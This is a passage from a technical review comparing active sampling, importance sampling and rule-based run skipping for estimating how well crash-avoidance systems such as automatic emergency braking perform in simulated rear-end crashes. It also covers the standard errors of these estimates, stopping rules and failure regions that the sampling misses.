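One solution is to optimise the plan for all the measures together, as *Optimal Subsampling Designs* does for the mean impact speed reduction, the mean injury risk reduction and the crash avoidance rate on the same Volvo data. Minimising the sum of the three variances does not work, because the speed reduction is in tens of km/h and the injury risk reduction is a few hundredths, so the speed reduction determines almost the whole plan. The plan chosen this way was only 46% efficient for the three measures jointly, so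 it would need 2.2 times as many draws as the best joint plan.

Dividing by the spread of the outcomes removes the effect of the units. If $y_i$ now lists the three outcomes of scenario $i$, $\theta$ lists their means and $V$ is a matrix that describes how the weighted deviations vary together, the plan becomes

$$\pi_i \propto p_i\sqrt{(y_i - \theta)^{\top} V^{-1} (y_i - \theta)}$$

This plan had a joint efficiency of 98%, so it would need about 2% more draws than the best joint plan. It took a tenth of a second to calculate, compared with almost a second for the best plan. These figures assume that the analyst knows every outcome and include only scenarios with a baseline crash. In practice, a model would have to predict the outcomes, and the efficiency would be lower.

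### Results on artificial data

Imberg and colleagues also tested active sampling on 24 artificial data sets of 1,000 cases each. Every case had a known variable $z$ and an unknown outcome $y$, and the task was to estimate the mean of $y$ from up to 250 draws. The relationship between $z$ and $y$ was strongly curved, gently curved or almost straight, and $z$ explained 10%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the variation in $y$. In half of the data sets all outcomes were positive, and in the other half they were centred on zero.

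The study compared active sampling with simple random sampling, importance sampling in proportion to $z$, and two methods that sample with equal probability but use $z$ to correct the estimate. The ratio estimator multiplies the known mean of $z$ by the ratio of $y$ to $z$ in the sample. The control variate method adjusts the sample mean of $y$ when the sample contains too many high or low values of $z$.

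When the outcomes were positive and the relationship was curved, active sampling with a flexible model had much smaller errors than any of these methods. Random forests, boosted trees and Gaussian processes all worked well as the model.

The standard methods owe their slight advantage on almost straight relationships to using the relationship without having to learn it. Suppose $y$ is exactly three times $z$. Importance sampling draws case $i$ with probability $z_i / \sum_j z_j$, so each draw contributes

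$$\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{3 z_i}{z_i / \sum_j z_j} = 3\sum_j z_j$$

If a fixed plan samples cases with probability exactly proportional to the outcome, dividing the sampled outcome by its probability gives the true total, so one draw is enough. Active sampling has to use its first draws to learn how the outcome varies across cases, which the fixed plan assumes is known. An engineer who already has a variable nearly proportional to the outcome therefore gains nothing from active sampling.

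The gains were smaller when outcomes were centred on zero, although active sampling still needed up to 30% fewer draws than simple random sampling. With positive outcomes, the ideal plan makes every contribution equal, as in the example with $z$, and the error disappears. With positive and negative outcomes, the ideal plan can only make the contributions equal in size, so the estimate still depends on how many of each sign are drawn. Estimates of a safety system's average benefit have the same limitation, because the plan is based on deviations from the mean and some crashes are always above it and others below. Even a perfect model would leave some error, with a lower limit of 0.7 points for the crash avoidance rate.

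On these data, active sampling was never less accurate than simple random sampling as long as it took prediction error into account, even when the researchers fitted a straight line to a strongly curved relationship. A flexible model did little harm when the true relationship was straight, so an analyst who is unsure of the shape of the relationship can safely choose a flexible model.

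## Whether knowledge of how crashes happen removes the need to learn

Active sampling uses simulations to learn which scenarios lead to crashes, but engineers can predict some outcomes without running a simulation. If a driver who looks away for three seconds and brakes moderately still stops in time, a driver who looks away for two seconds and brakes harder will stop too. Yang and colleagues tested whether this knowledge makes the learning unnecessary by repeating the comparison between active sampling and importance sampling on the 44 Volvo crashes. They added rules for skipping runs with a known outcome, stratification by prototype event, and larger batches. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the *Journal of Safety Research* in 2026.

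### Four rules for skipping runs

Yang and colleagues call the first feature adaptive sample space reduction (ASSR). It assumes that a crash never becomes milder when the glance gets longer or the braking weaker, and that the safety system never causes a crash. Four rules follow for each prototype event:

1. If a baseline run ends without a crash, no scenario with a shorter glance and harder braking ends in a crash either.
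2. If the baseline run ends without a crash, the countermeasure run is unnecessary.
3. If the safety system prevents the crash in one scenario, it also prevents the crash in every milder one.
4. The longest glance with the weakest braking gives the event's highest impact speed. If a milder scenario already reaches that speed, the driver never braked before the impact, and every scenario more extreme than that one has the same impact speed.

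The rear-end example, in which a car approaches a stationary car at 72 km/h, shows how much the rules can save. The table gives the baseline impact speed in km/h for seven glances and three braking levels. A dash means there is no crash.

| Braking | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (3.7 m/s²) | – | – | 20 | 48 | 65 | 72 | 72 |
| Medium (6 m/s²) | – | – | – | 23 | 60 | 72 | 72 |
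| Hard (9 m/s²) | – | – | – | – | 53 | 72 | 72 |

Simulating all 21 scenarios with and without the safety system takes 42 runs. One baseline run with a 1-second glance and weak braking ends without a crash, which shows that all six scenarios in the first two columns are harmless. Two more baseline runs, at 2 seconds with medium braking and at 3 seconds with hard braking, also end without a crash and show that the other three scenarios marked with a dash are harmless. None of these nine scenarios needs a run with the safety system, so three runs replace 18.

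At the other end of the grid, the runs at 6 seconds with weak braking and 5 seconds with hard braking both give 72 km/h. These two runs determine the baseline results for all six scenarios in the last two columns. They do not determine the countermeasure results, because the safety system delays the impact and may give a distracted driver time to brake. If the system prevents the crash at 4 seconds with medium braking, it also prevents the crashes at 3 seconds with medium braking and 4 seconds with hard braking, which saves two countermeasure runs. The total is then 11 baseline and 10 countermeasure runs, half of the original 42.

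This count assumes that the scenarios happen to be run in a favorable order. A first run with an attentive driver who brakes hard, for example, would rule out no other scenarios. Yang and colleagues therefore draw scenarios in small batches and shrink the list by applying the rules after each batch. Removing harmless scenarios does not bias the estimate, because they add zero to both the numerator and the denominator of the target quantity.

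Bärgman and colleagues had used a simpler version of the rules on 103 German rear-end crashes. They simulated the middle glance first and moved to shorter or longer glances, depending on the result, until they found the shortest glance that led to a crash. They then ran longer glances until two in a row gave the same impact speed. This produced all 41,406 baseline results from 16,278 runs, a saving of 61%. The saving was smaller when drivers looked away for shorter periods, because fewer crashes then happened without any braking. It was 27% with Swedish glance data, which had 27 glance durations instead of 67. It was 6% when the researchers cut all glances at 3 seconds, to imitate a driver monitoring system, and zero when they cut them at 2 seconds.

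### Counting every original crash equally

Yang and colleagues weighted the 44 prototype events equally, whereas Imberg and colleagues had pooled them. An example supports equal weights. Suppose two kinds of traffic situation each occur 100 times, and one leads to a crash with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.06. A crash database will then contain 60 crashes of the first kind and 6 of the second, which is the correct ratio of ten to one. Pooling weights each crash by its probability again, which makes the ratio a hundred to one.

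Giving events equal influence requires a correction, because their crash probabilities differ greatly. The highest was about 21,000 times the lowest in the German data and about 2,500 times in the Volvo data. One way to correct for this is post-stratification, which means drawing from the whole list and reweighting the results afterwards, so that each simulated crash counts in inverse proportion to the crash probability of its event. Bärgman and colleagues also capped the weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles so that no single event could dominate. As a result, the events with the rarest crashes count for less than their equal share.

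Stratification instead draws separately within each event, estimates the benefit for each one, and averages the 44 results. No event can then go short of draws by chance, but some may still have few simulated crashes. Yang and colleagues therefore pull the estimate $\hat\mu_k$ for event $k$ towards the overall mean $\bar\mu$:

$$\tilde\mu_k = \bar\mu + \rho_k(\hat\mu_k - \bar\mu), \qquad \rho_k = \frac{n_k\sigma_u^2}{n_k\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_k^2}$$

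Here $\tilde\mu_k$ is the adjusted estimate, $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance between events, $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance within the event, and $n_k$ is the number of simulated crashes for the event. If both variances are 100 and the event has four crashes, $\rho_k$ is 0.8, so an estimate of 30 km/h for the event becomes 28 km/h when the overall mean is 20 km/h.

An event without any simulated crash gets the overall mean. The paper does not specify whether these adjusted values are used only to plan the sampling or also in the final average. Including them in the average would introduce a small bias. For example, if the system prevented every crash in such an event, using the overall rate of 84.5% would lower the final result by about a third of a percentage point.

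### What the rules and stratification changed

Without ASSR or stratification, active sampling had a lower RMSE than both density and severity sampling on all three measures (mean impact speed reduction, crash avoidance rate and injury risk reduction), except in small samples, where the methods performed alike. Unlike in the 2024 study, active sampling kept its advantage even on measures for which the sampling plan was not optimised. Yang and colleagues point out that the three measures are highly correlated, but the two measures in the 2024 study probably were too.

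Another possible explanation is the new weighting of the events. The learned plan raised the probabilities of events with few predicted crashes, because the estimate would multiply their results. The fixed plans did not. For the same glance and braking, severity sampling drew from the event with the highest possible impact speed ten times as often as from the event with the lowest, although both events counted equally.

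Stratification removes this handicap because each event gets its own draws and its maximum impact speed no longer affects the plan. With stratification, ASSR, or both, severity sampling performed about as well as active sampling. With ASSR, stratification still improved the estimate of the crash avoidance rate but made little difference to the other two measures.

Active sampling also gained a great deal from the rules. At 6,000 simulations, ASSR cut the RMSE of active sampling by 32% to 89%, depending on the measure, though Yang and colleagues give the largest reduction as 90% in their abstract. By the square-root rule, achieving a 32% lower error by adding runs would take about twice as many, and an 89% lower error would take more than 80 times as many.

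With more runs, active sampling without stratification approached the accuracy of the stratified version, because the model learned the differences between events. Importance sampling could not learn them, so it remained less accurate without stratification than with it. Yang writes in the thesis that stratification helped active sampling more than importance sampling, but the explanation given there and the results in the paper both imply that it helped importance sampling more.

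The error for injury risk stayed oddly level over a wide range of sample sizes. Yang and colleagues suggest this was because much of the parameter space contains harmless or mild scenarios, while injury risk rises steeply with speed. The estimate therefore depends on a few severe crashes and improves only when the sample contains enough of them.

According to the thesis, importance sampling with ASSR outperformed active sampling on some measures, whereas the paper reports that the two performed equally. These descriptions differ little, since with 200 repetitions, two RMSEs must differ by roughly 14% before chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison also slightly favours the fixed plan, because the researchers chose to include severity sampling after seeing that it did better than density sampling, which they acknowledge an analyst cannot know in advance.

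### Why the fixed plan caught up

Yang and colleagues explain the result by an overlap between the two methods. The machine-learning model steers draws towards scenarios that are likely to crash, and ASSR achieves much of the same effect by logic. The five-scenario example shows how large the overlap can be. A single run with a 1-second glance rules out both harmless glances. The table gives the standard error of the mean speed reduction, in km/h, for 100 draws before and after removing them.

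| Plan | All five scenarios | Harmless scenarios removed |
|---|---|---|
| Density sampling | 3.5 | 0.87 |
| Severity sampling | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| First learned plan | 1.3 | 0.70 |
| Ideal plan | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model mostly had to learn which scenarios end in a crash. Once that is known, the sampling plans differ only in how they divide the draws among the crashes, and a plan based on a rough guess at severity comes within 10% of the ideal plan.

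For one of the three measures, the rules make even sampling unnecessary. To find every baseline crash in an event, the search starts with the longest glance and the hardest braking. If this run crashes, the same glance with weaker braking also crashes, so the search moves to the next shorter glance. If it does not crash, shorter glances with the same braking do not crash either, so the search moves to the next weaker braking level. Eight runs are enough for the grid of 21 scenarios.

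Each run determines the outcomes for a whole row or column, so the Volvo grid of 67 glances and 15 braking levels takes at most 67 + 15 − 1 = 81 runs per event. A second search with the safety system switched on finds the crashes it fails to prevent. For all 44 events, the two searches take at most 7,128 runs, which is 8% of the full grid, or about four hours on the computer that Imberg and colleagues used. Together they give the exact crash avoidance rate, with no sampling error and no model.

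The same search cannot give the exact speed reduction, because every crash with some braking has its own impact speed. This may explain why ASSR's gains varied so much between measures. As the rules determine the outcomes of more scenarios in the grid, more random draws land on scenarios that need no new run, and this happens fastest for a yes/no outcome.

### Total runs and waiting time

Yang and colleagues tested active sampling, with both ASSR and stratification, in batches of 44, 132 and 440 scenarios, or one, three and ten per prototype event in each round. For the same total number of simulations, the error was slightly higher with batches of 132 than with 44, and more noticeably higher with 440, because larger batches left fewer chances to improve the sampling plan.

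Larger batches are supposed to make up for this loss by shortening the wait, but the researchers measured only the errors. One run takes 53 seconds, so the wait can be calculated. Suppose an analyst needs 1,320 scenarios and skips no runs. Under rule 2, the baseline runs of each batch must finish before the countermeasure runs start.

| Scenarios per batch | Number of batches | Time with 26 threads | Time with 440 threads |
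|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 30 | 106 min | 53 min |
| 132 | 10 | 106 min | 18 min |
| 440 | 3 | 90 min | 5 min |

On the 26-thread computer, batches of 132 save no time. Batches of 440 save only 15%, and the extra runs needed for the same accuracy take up some or all of that saving. On a large cluster, the time saved can easily exceed the time spent on extra runs. Yang recommends larger batches when computing capacity is not very limited and the required sample is large. The paper also mentions changing the batch size during the process, so an analyst could use small batches while the model learns quickly and larger ones later.

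ASSR also removes an advantage of importance sampling, which can normally start all its runs at once. With ASSR, each batch depends on the results of the previous one and has to wait for them, as in active sampling.

### When a longer glance leads to a milder crash

The first rule is safe for rear-end crashes as long as the following driver's actions do not affect how the car ahead moves. A driver who brakes later or more weakly is always at least as far along the road as one who brakes earlier and harder, so if the former never reaches the car ahead, the latter does not either.

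Impact speed is less predictable. The simulator records it as the relative speed of the two cars, which also depends on what the car ahead is doing when they collide. Suppose a car travelling at 28 m/s closes in on one travelling at 25 m/s, and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² from 5.5 seconds after the critical moment. A driver who looks away for at least 4.5 seconds hits the car ahead after 5 seconds, before it brakes, at a relative speed of 11 km/h. A driver who looks away for only 3 seconds and then brakes at 3.7 m/s² falls back a little but later hits the braking car at 30 km/h.

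In such an event, the longest glance does not give the highest impact speed. Severity sampling and the random forest would both take 11 km/h as the maximum impact speed, although much worse crashes are possible. This makes the sampling plan less efficient but does not bias the estimate.

The third rule also depends on how the safety system is designed. A hypothetical system that hands control back when it detects braking might prevent a crash when the driver is still looking away, but fail when the driver looks up earlier and brakes too weakly. The simulator must also return the same result every time it runs the same scenario. If it included random sensor errors, one successful intervention would not prove that the system would succeed in every milder scenario.

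A wrong prediction only makes active sampling less precise, but a wrong rule can bias the estimate. If ASSR wrongly removes a scenario, more runs cannot correct the error because the sample can never contain that scenario.

The first rule can fail at crossings. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is 30 metres from a crossing point and travels at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian will step into its path after 3.6 seconds. A driver who never brakes has passed by then. A driver who starts braking at 3.7 m/s² within 1.6 seconds stops before the crossing point. A driver who starts braking at the same rate after 1.8 seconds reaches it at 12 km/h, just as the pedestrian steps out. The most distracted driver, who never brakes, does not crash, so the rule would remove every scenario in the event, including the one in which the car hits the pedestrian.

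### Crashes that the safety system causes

The second rule skips the countermeasure run whenever the baseline run ends without a crash. This rule holds for automatic emergency braking in a simulation with only two cars, because extra braking never brings the following car closer to the one ahead. On the road, when a car brakes suddenly, a third car may hit it from behind. Yang notes that unnecessary interventions can be dangerous as well as irritating.

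Other systems can cause crashes more directly. A system that steers may avoid one car and hit another, and an automated driving system replaces the driver even when the driver would have coped. People may also change their behaviour. Bärgman and colleagues cite an experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018) in which about 30% of drivers hit an object while watching the road, because they expected the car to avoid it.

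Dropping the second rule would not bring these crashes into the result. The target quantity covers only scenarios with a baseline crash, so even a complete grid of simulations would leave out new ones. To count them, the analyst would need a different target, such as the net reduction in crashes:

$$\theta_{\text{net}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i r_i - \sum_i p_i r_i'}{\sum_i p_i r_i}$$

where $r_i'$ is 1 if the countermeasure run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. In the five-scenario example, the crash avoidance rate is 67%. Suppose the system also caused a crash in 1% of the scenarios with an attentive driver, who makes up 85% of traffic. The crash avoidance rate would still be 67%, but the net reduction would be only 52.5%.

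Estimating the net reduction takes many more runs, because the analyst has to simulate the system in scenarios that are harmless without it. These scenarios carry 61.5% of the weight in the Volvo data, and they are the ones ASSR removes. Rules about glances and braking would help little in finding the new crashes, because a false alarm can occur even when the driver is attentive.

### Choosing between rules and learning

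Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot be used everywhere. The rules need parameters, such as the length of a glance, for which it is known whether an increase makes a scenario more or less severe. Some newer methods, such as that of Zorin and Mercier (2024), use machine learning to generate complete traffic scenarios directly from data, without explicit parameters. There is then no obvious way to tell which of two scenarios is milder, and so the outcome of one cannot be inferred from the other.

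Yang's thesis limits the claim further. It states that the bounds beyond which severity stops increasing apply "at least for rear-end crashes", and it notes that crashes with pedestrians and cyclists have more complex causes. The glance and braking model does not suit these crashes, and several causes may need separate models.

Yang and colleagues recommend using the rules with both methods when the rules hold, and find importance sampling with ASSR highly efficient in those cases. When the rules do not hold, active sampling is the better choice. The thesis adds that importance sampling suits small samples when the analyst has good prior information, while active sampling suits large samples or cases without such information.

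An analyst who is unsure whether the rules hold can test them by simulating a small sample of the scenarios whose outcomes were inferred from the rules. If 60 such scenarios, drawn at random by weight, all turn out as inferred, the analyst can be 95% confident that the rules are wrong for no more than 5% of the inferred scenarios by weight. In the pedestrian example, a few of these runs would probably expose the mistake if late braking were common, but a rare failure might not appear in any of the 60.

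## Whether the estimates and their error bars can be trusted

The comparisons between sampling methods measured each estimate against a true value that the researchers knew. An engineer who simulates 2,000 of 44,220 scenarios has only the estimate and its standard error. The estimate may be biased or have high variance, and the standard error may be too small to reveal the problem.

### What the proof assumes

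The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, which in its basic form requires independent draws. In active sampling, each batch depends on earlier results. Imberg and colleagues therefore use a version of the theorem that Brown published in 1971. It requires only that the error of each batch is zero on average, whatever happened before, and inverse probability weighting guarantees that. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value, with approximately normal errors, as the number of batches grows. The proof has three main conditions:

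- No scenario's chance of being drawn may come too close to zero. If a glance with a weight of 0.04 had a one-in-a-million chance, a single draw of it would add 40,000 to an average that cannot exceed 1.
- The variance must keep adding up as batches accumulate. A plan so good that new batches add no error would break this condition, but the estimate would then be exact.
- The dependence between batches must fade. Otherwise a few early results could steer the plan for good, and one run would give no idea of how much the estimate varies between runs.

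Imberg and colleagues argue that their method meets the third condition because each result has little influence on the model. The first condition is the easiest to break by accident, since a model that overfits underestimates its own errors. The analyst can check it before drawing anything, because the ratio $p_i/\pi_i$ is known for every scenario on the list, including those never drawn. Drawing a tenth of each batch by weight keeps this ratio at 10 or below and raises the standard error by at most about 5%.

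The proof also assumes many batches of limited size, so it does not cover a run with three batches of 440. Imberg and colleagues expect the same result for a few very large batches but have not proved it.

### What happens when the plan ignores prediction error

The sampling plan can miss a scenario entirely, as the five-scenario example shows. AEB reduces the impact speed after a 2-second glance by 20 km/h. Suppose the model predicts 25 km/h, which is also the current estimate of the mean, and gets everything else right. If the formula leaves out the prediction error $\sigma$, it draws each crash in proportion to its weight times its predicted distance from the mean. That distance is zero for the 2-second glance, so the plan never draws the scenario that causes two thirds of the baseline crashes.

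All further draws go to the 3-second and 5-second glances. As they outweigh the first batch, the estimate settles at (0.45 + 0.25) / (0.015 + 0.005) = 35 km/h instead of 25. After 100 such draws the calculated standard error is about 0.8 km/h, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 33.5 to 36.5. Adding $\sigma$ brings the glance back:

| $\sigma$ in the formula (km/h) | Draws that go to the 2-second glance | Standard error at 100 draws (km/h) |
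|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | estimate settles at 35 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 46% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.70 |

The model's real error for this glance is 5 km/h, and with $\sigma$ set to that value the plan is almost as accurate as the ideal one. Doubling $\sigma$ reduces accuracy very little, but setting it far too low reduces accuracy a great deal, so an analyst in doubt should choose the higher value.

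The example keeps the plan fixed, but the real algorithm would change it as the estimate drifted. At an estimate of 26 km/h, the 2-second glance would get 18% of the draws and the estimate would start to recover. Ignoring $\sigma$ is therefore more likely to make the estimate erratic than permanently wrong.

The experiments are consistent with this. On the artificial data, the version of active sampling that ignored prediction error did worse than simple random sampling, especially when the known variable explained little of the outcome, when outcomes were centred on zero, and when the fitted model had the wrong shape. On the 44 Volvo crashes, Imberg and colleagues found the full method much more accurate than this version. But there the simpler version also used the predicted crash probability instead of its square root, so ignoring prediction error may not explain the whole difference.

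The full method never did worse than simple random sampling on the 24 artificial data sets, but no theorem guarantees this for a new problem. Li and colleagues have such a theorem for their method, which mixes equal-probability sampling with a learned sampling plan, but the theorem holds only in large samples and assumes that the estimates of the model's errors become accurate. To allow for errors in those estimates, they choose the mixture with the smallest worst-case variance when the estimates can be off by up to a set amount.

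Their test on an American election survey also shows that a poor sampling plan can still give valid error bars. They trained the model on little data, so its uncertainty estimates were bad, and the active plan gave noisier results than sampling with equal chances. Its intervals were wider, but they still contained the true value in about 90% of 500 trials, as intended.

### Three ways to calculate the standard error

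To calculate a standard error for a ratio, the analyst first works out how much each draw pulls on the estimate. For draw $j$ of scenario $i$, this is

$$e_j = \frac{p_i\, r_i\,(y_i - \hat\theta)}{\hat D\, \pi_i}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that applied when the draw was made and $\hat D$ is the estimated probability of a baseline crash. Imberg and colleagues propose three ways to get from these values to a standard error. The pooled estimator uses the scatter of the draws within each batch, and the martingale estimator uses the scatter between the batches. If batch $b$ has $n_b$ draws with mean $\bar e_b$ and variance $s_b^2$, and there are $m$ draws in total, then

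$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_b n_b\, s_b^2, \qquad \text{SE}^2_{\text{martingale}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_b n_b^2\, \bar e_b^{\,2}$$

The third method, the bootstrap, draws a new sample of the same size from the existing results, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate. The spread of the estimates over several hundred repetitions is used as the standard error. The bootstrap needs no new simulations, but it takes too much computation to repeat after every batch, so Imberg and colleagues recommend it for the end of the run. The other two methods are quick enough for monitoring. The pooled estimator needs at least two draws per batch.

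Imberg and colleagues tested the intervals on the Volvo crashes, sampling in batches of ten, with 300 repetitions in the 2022 preprint and 500 in the 2024 version. In small samples, the intervals contained the true value clearly less than 95% of the time. As the sample grew, coverage approached 95% fairly quickly with the pooled and bootstrap estimators. The martingale estimator had somewhat lower coverage and needed more batches to approach 95%. Coverage took more draws to reach 95% for the crash avoidance rate than for the mean speed reduction. With 500 repetitions, chance can move measured coverage by about 2 percentage points either way.

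The martingale estimator is slower because its sample size is the number of batches, while for the others it is the number of draws. After 100 draws in batches of ten, it has only ten numbers. Even if those were normally distributed, its interval would cover the true value only about 90% of the time.

The other cause of low coverage is that small samples often miss a kind of crash. In the five-scenario example, 13% of samples of 100 draws by weight have crashes only from the 2-second glance. Every crash in these samples has the same outcome, so the estimate is 20 km/h with a standard error of zero. The estimated crash avoidance rate is 100%, also with a standard error of zero, although the true rate is 67%.

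*Pro-Active Inference* develops a better variance estimator for small samples, but for a mean, not a ratio. One can also replace the normal approximation with a concentration inequality, a formula that bounds the error at any sample size. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this for failure probabilities. Such formulas usually need an upper limit on what a single draw can contribute, which is another reason to cap $p_i/\pi_i$. They also give wider intervals. For a baseline crash probability of 38.5% and 2,000 draws by weight, Hoeffding's inequality gives ±3.0 percentage points, compared with ±2.1 from the normal approximation.

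### When to stop

Yang and colleagues describe three kinds of stopping rule. One uses a region of practical equivalence, for which experts first agree on a difference too small to matter. If they settle on 5 percentage points for the crash avoidance rate, sampling stops when the standard error falls to 2.5 points. Density sampling should reach this loose target after about 670 pairs of runs, not long after active sampling begins to show an advantage, so active sampling would save few runs.

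The second rule uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error as a percentage of the estimate, with 2.5% as a typical limit. For a mean speed reduction of 23.3 km/h, the standard error has to fall to about 0.6 km/h. The number of runs needed depends on whether the analyst reports the share of crashes avoided or the share that remain, although the two always add up to 100% and contain the same information. A crash avoidance rate of 84.5% can have a standard error of up to 2.1 percentage points. For the remaining 15.5%, the limit is only 0.39 points, which takes about 30 times as many runs to reach.

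The third rule is to stop after a fixed number of simulations, for example 10% of all possible ones. For the Volvo crashes that means 8,844 runs, or about five hours on the computer used in the study. This rule does not guarantee any particular accuracy, but the stopping point does not depend on the results.

If a stopping rule depends on the results, the analyst checks the standard error after each batch and stops the first time it is low enough. Sampling is therefore more likely to stop when the standard error happens to be too low. Suppose the analyst in the five-scenario example checks after 20 draws by weight. In 38% of samples, all the crashes come from the 2-second glance. The standard error is then zero, which meets any precision target, and sampling ends with the conclusion that AEB prevents every crash. Requiring a minimum number of crashes with different outcomes before the rule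 applies would prevent the worst of these cases.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that this weakness is general. However hard the problem is, a test based on the estimated variance will very probably be passed at some sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. A popular substitute is the effective sample size, the number of ordinary draws that would give an equally stable estimate. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) concludes that the effective sample size is a reasonable check on the sampling plan but does not measure the quality of the estimate.

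### Crash regions that nobody has found

A sampling plan can also miss a whole group of crashes in as many simulations as the analyst can practically run. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove this for a simple case. Let $X$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the system fails when $X$ is above 3 or below −3. The true failure probability is 0.27%, half on each side. An analyst who knows only about the upper region draws samples from a normal distribution centred on 3.

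This plan gives every value some chance of being drawn, so the estimate is unbiased. But a value below −3 comes up only about once in a billion draws, and it has a weight of more than 700,000. Any realistic sample therefore gives an estimate of about 0.135%, half the true value, yet with 10,000 draws the calculated standard error is less than 2% of the estimate.

Adaptive methods can make the same mistake. Arief and colleagues tested several on a problem with two failure regions. A basic version of the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a single normal distribution to the most dangerous results so far, found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, mostly with a reported relative error below 5%. A method that approaches failure through increasingly strict thresholds gave estimates 30–40% too low. A cross-entropy version with two normal distributions did well, but an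 analyst who does not know how many regions exist cannot tell how many distributions to use.

Arief and colleagues address this by estimating an upper limit on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. Like the first rule of ASSR, their method assumes that if one scenario is safe, every milder one is safe too. Any scenario not yet shown to be safe counts as a possible failure. In the five-scenario example, a harmless run with an attentive driver gives an upper limit of 15% on the crash rate, and a harmless run with a 1-second glance lowers that limit to 6%, the true rate. For larger problems, they train a neural network to mark out the possible failures, adjust it so that it never labels an unproven scenario as safe, and then apply importance sampling to the marked region.

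One test of the method simulated an automated car following a human driver who changes acceleration at random 15 times in a minute. About 1,000 runs, taking some 400 seconds, were enough to judge whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for plain random simulation. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory beyond normal distributions. The guarantee still requires that more extreme inputs are never safer, and the upper limit on the crash rate can be far too high if the neural network is poor.

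The same property protects active sampling on the rear-end crashes. Its 44 starting runs use the longest glance and the weakest braking, so if an event can end in a crash, its starting run will. At a crossing, the most distracted driver may pass before the pedestrian steps out, so the starting run could end without a crash. The model might then predict that the whole event is harmless.

Later work has found the same problem elsewhere:

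- Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, show that with too few draws and a poor plan, the estimate settles on the probability of a smaller event inside the one of interest, or finds no failures at all. They relate the number of draws needed to how far the plan differs from the natural distribution of failures, which an analyst seldom knows beforehand.
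- *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a test problem with three failure regions. As failures become rarer, adaptive methods easily overlook the third region, which biases the estimate.
- Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding errors to the perceived position of a nearby vehicle. In 2,000 ordinary random simulations, the truck never crashed. A search method based on a generative model then found nine collisions in 300 runs, with position errors about as likely as those in the random simulations. Another method, based on reinforcement learning, caused a collision in 95% of its runs, but they all followed one similar pattern.

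Two thousand runs without a crash give an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero, but they only show, with 95% confidence, that the crash probability under those conditions is below about 0.15%.

However, some missed regions hardly affect the estimate. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that the usual variance criteria are too strict about secondary regions. If the lower failure region in the normal example began at −4.5 instead of −3, missing it would make the estimate only 0.25% too low. The theoretical variance would still be enormous, because a draw from that region would have a huge weight, even though it almost never happens.

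*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) offers a reliability check based on the weights of the draws, and shows that estimates can still jump after 100,000 draws when the weights vary too much. The check can miss a region that no draw has reached. When the list of scenarios is finite, the analyst can do better by checking every scenario's weight.

### When the model supplies the answer

Unlike active sampling, an estimate taken directly from a surrogate, such as a Gaussian process, is biased when the model is wrong. If the surrogate predicts a reduction of 25 km/h instead of 20 after a 2-second glance and is right about the rest, the estimated mean is

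$$\frac{0.04 \times 25 + 0.45 + 0.25}{0.06} \approx 28.3 \text{ km/h}$$

Simulating the 2-second glance would correct the surrogate's error, but more runs of the other four scenarios would not. A rule that picks the most uncertain scenario will not choose that glance if the surrogate's uncertainty about it is small. The error bar has the same weakness because it comes from the same assumptions as the prediction.

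Correcting the surrogate's predictions with randomly drawn runs fixes both the estimate and its error bar. With 100 draws under the plan with $\sigma$ = 5 km/h, the average estimate is again 25 km/h, and its standard error is about 0.36 km/h, compared with 0.67 km/h for active sampling without the predictions.

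## Whether the gains hold for rarer crashes, more parameters and real roads

Both tests of active sampling on a real safety system used the same 44 Volvo rear-end crashes and varied only how long the driver looked away and how hard the driver braked. Rear-end crashes made up 7.2% of fatal crashes in the United States in 2017, according to *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* (Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe, 2022). Automated vehicles crash less often, and their crash scenarios have many more parameters. Every estimate also depends on crash data and a driver model, and no sampling plan can correct errors in either.

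### Rarer crashes

Crashes were common in the Volvo baseline runs, at 38.5% when weighted by how often each scenario occurs. Even the event with the rarest crashes had one crash in every 2,500 draws. More than a third of density sampling's draws are already crashes, so a better plan can gain little. If all crashes are equally far from the mean outcome, a perfect plan needs 38.5% as many draws as density sampling, compared with 0.1% as many if the crash share were 0.1%.

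A learned plan achieves only part of this, because the model rarely rules out the harmless scenarios completely. Suppose it recognises every crash with certainty but still gives each harmless scenario a small crash probability $\hat r$. If $P$ is the true crash share, the plan cuts the variance of density sampling by a factor of

$$G = \frac{1}{P + (1-P)\sqrt{\hat r}}$$

| Crash share $P$ | $G$ if $\hat r$ = 1% | $G$ if $\hat r$ = 0.01% | Perfect plan |
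|---|---|---|---|
| 38.5% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

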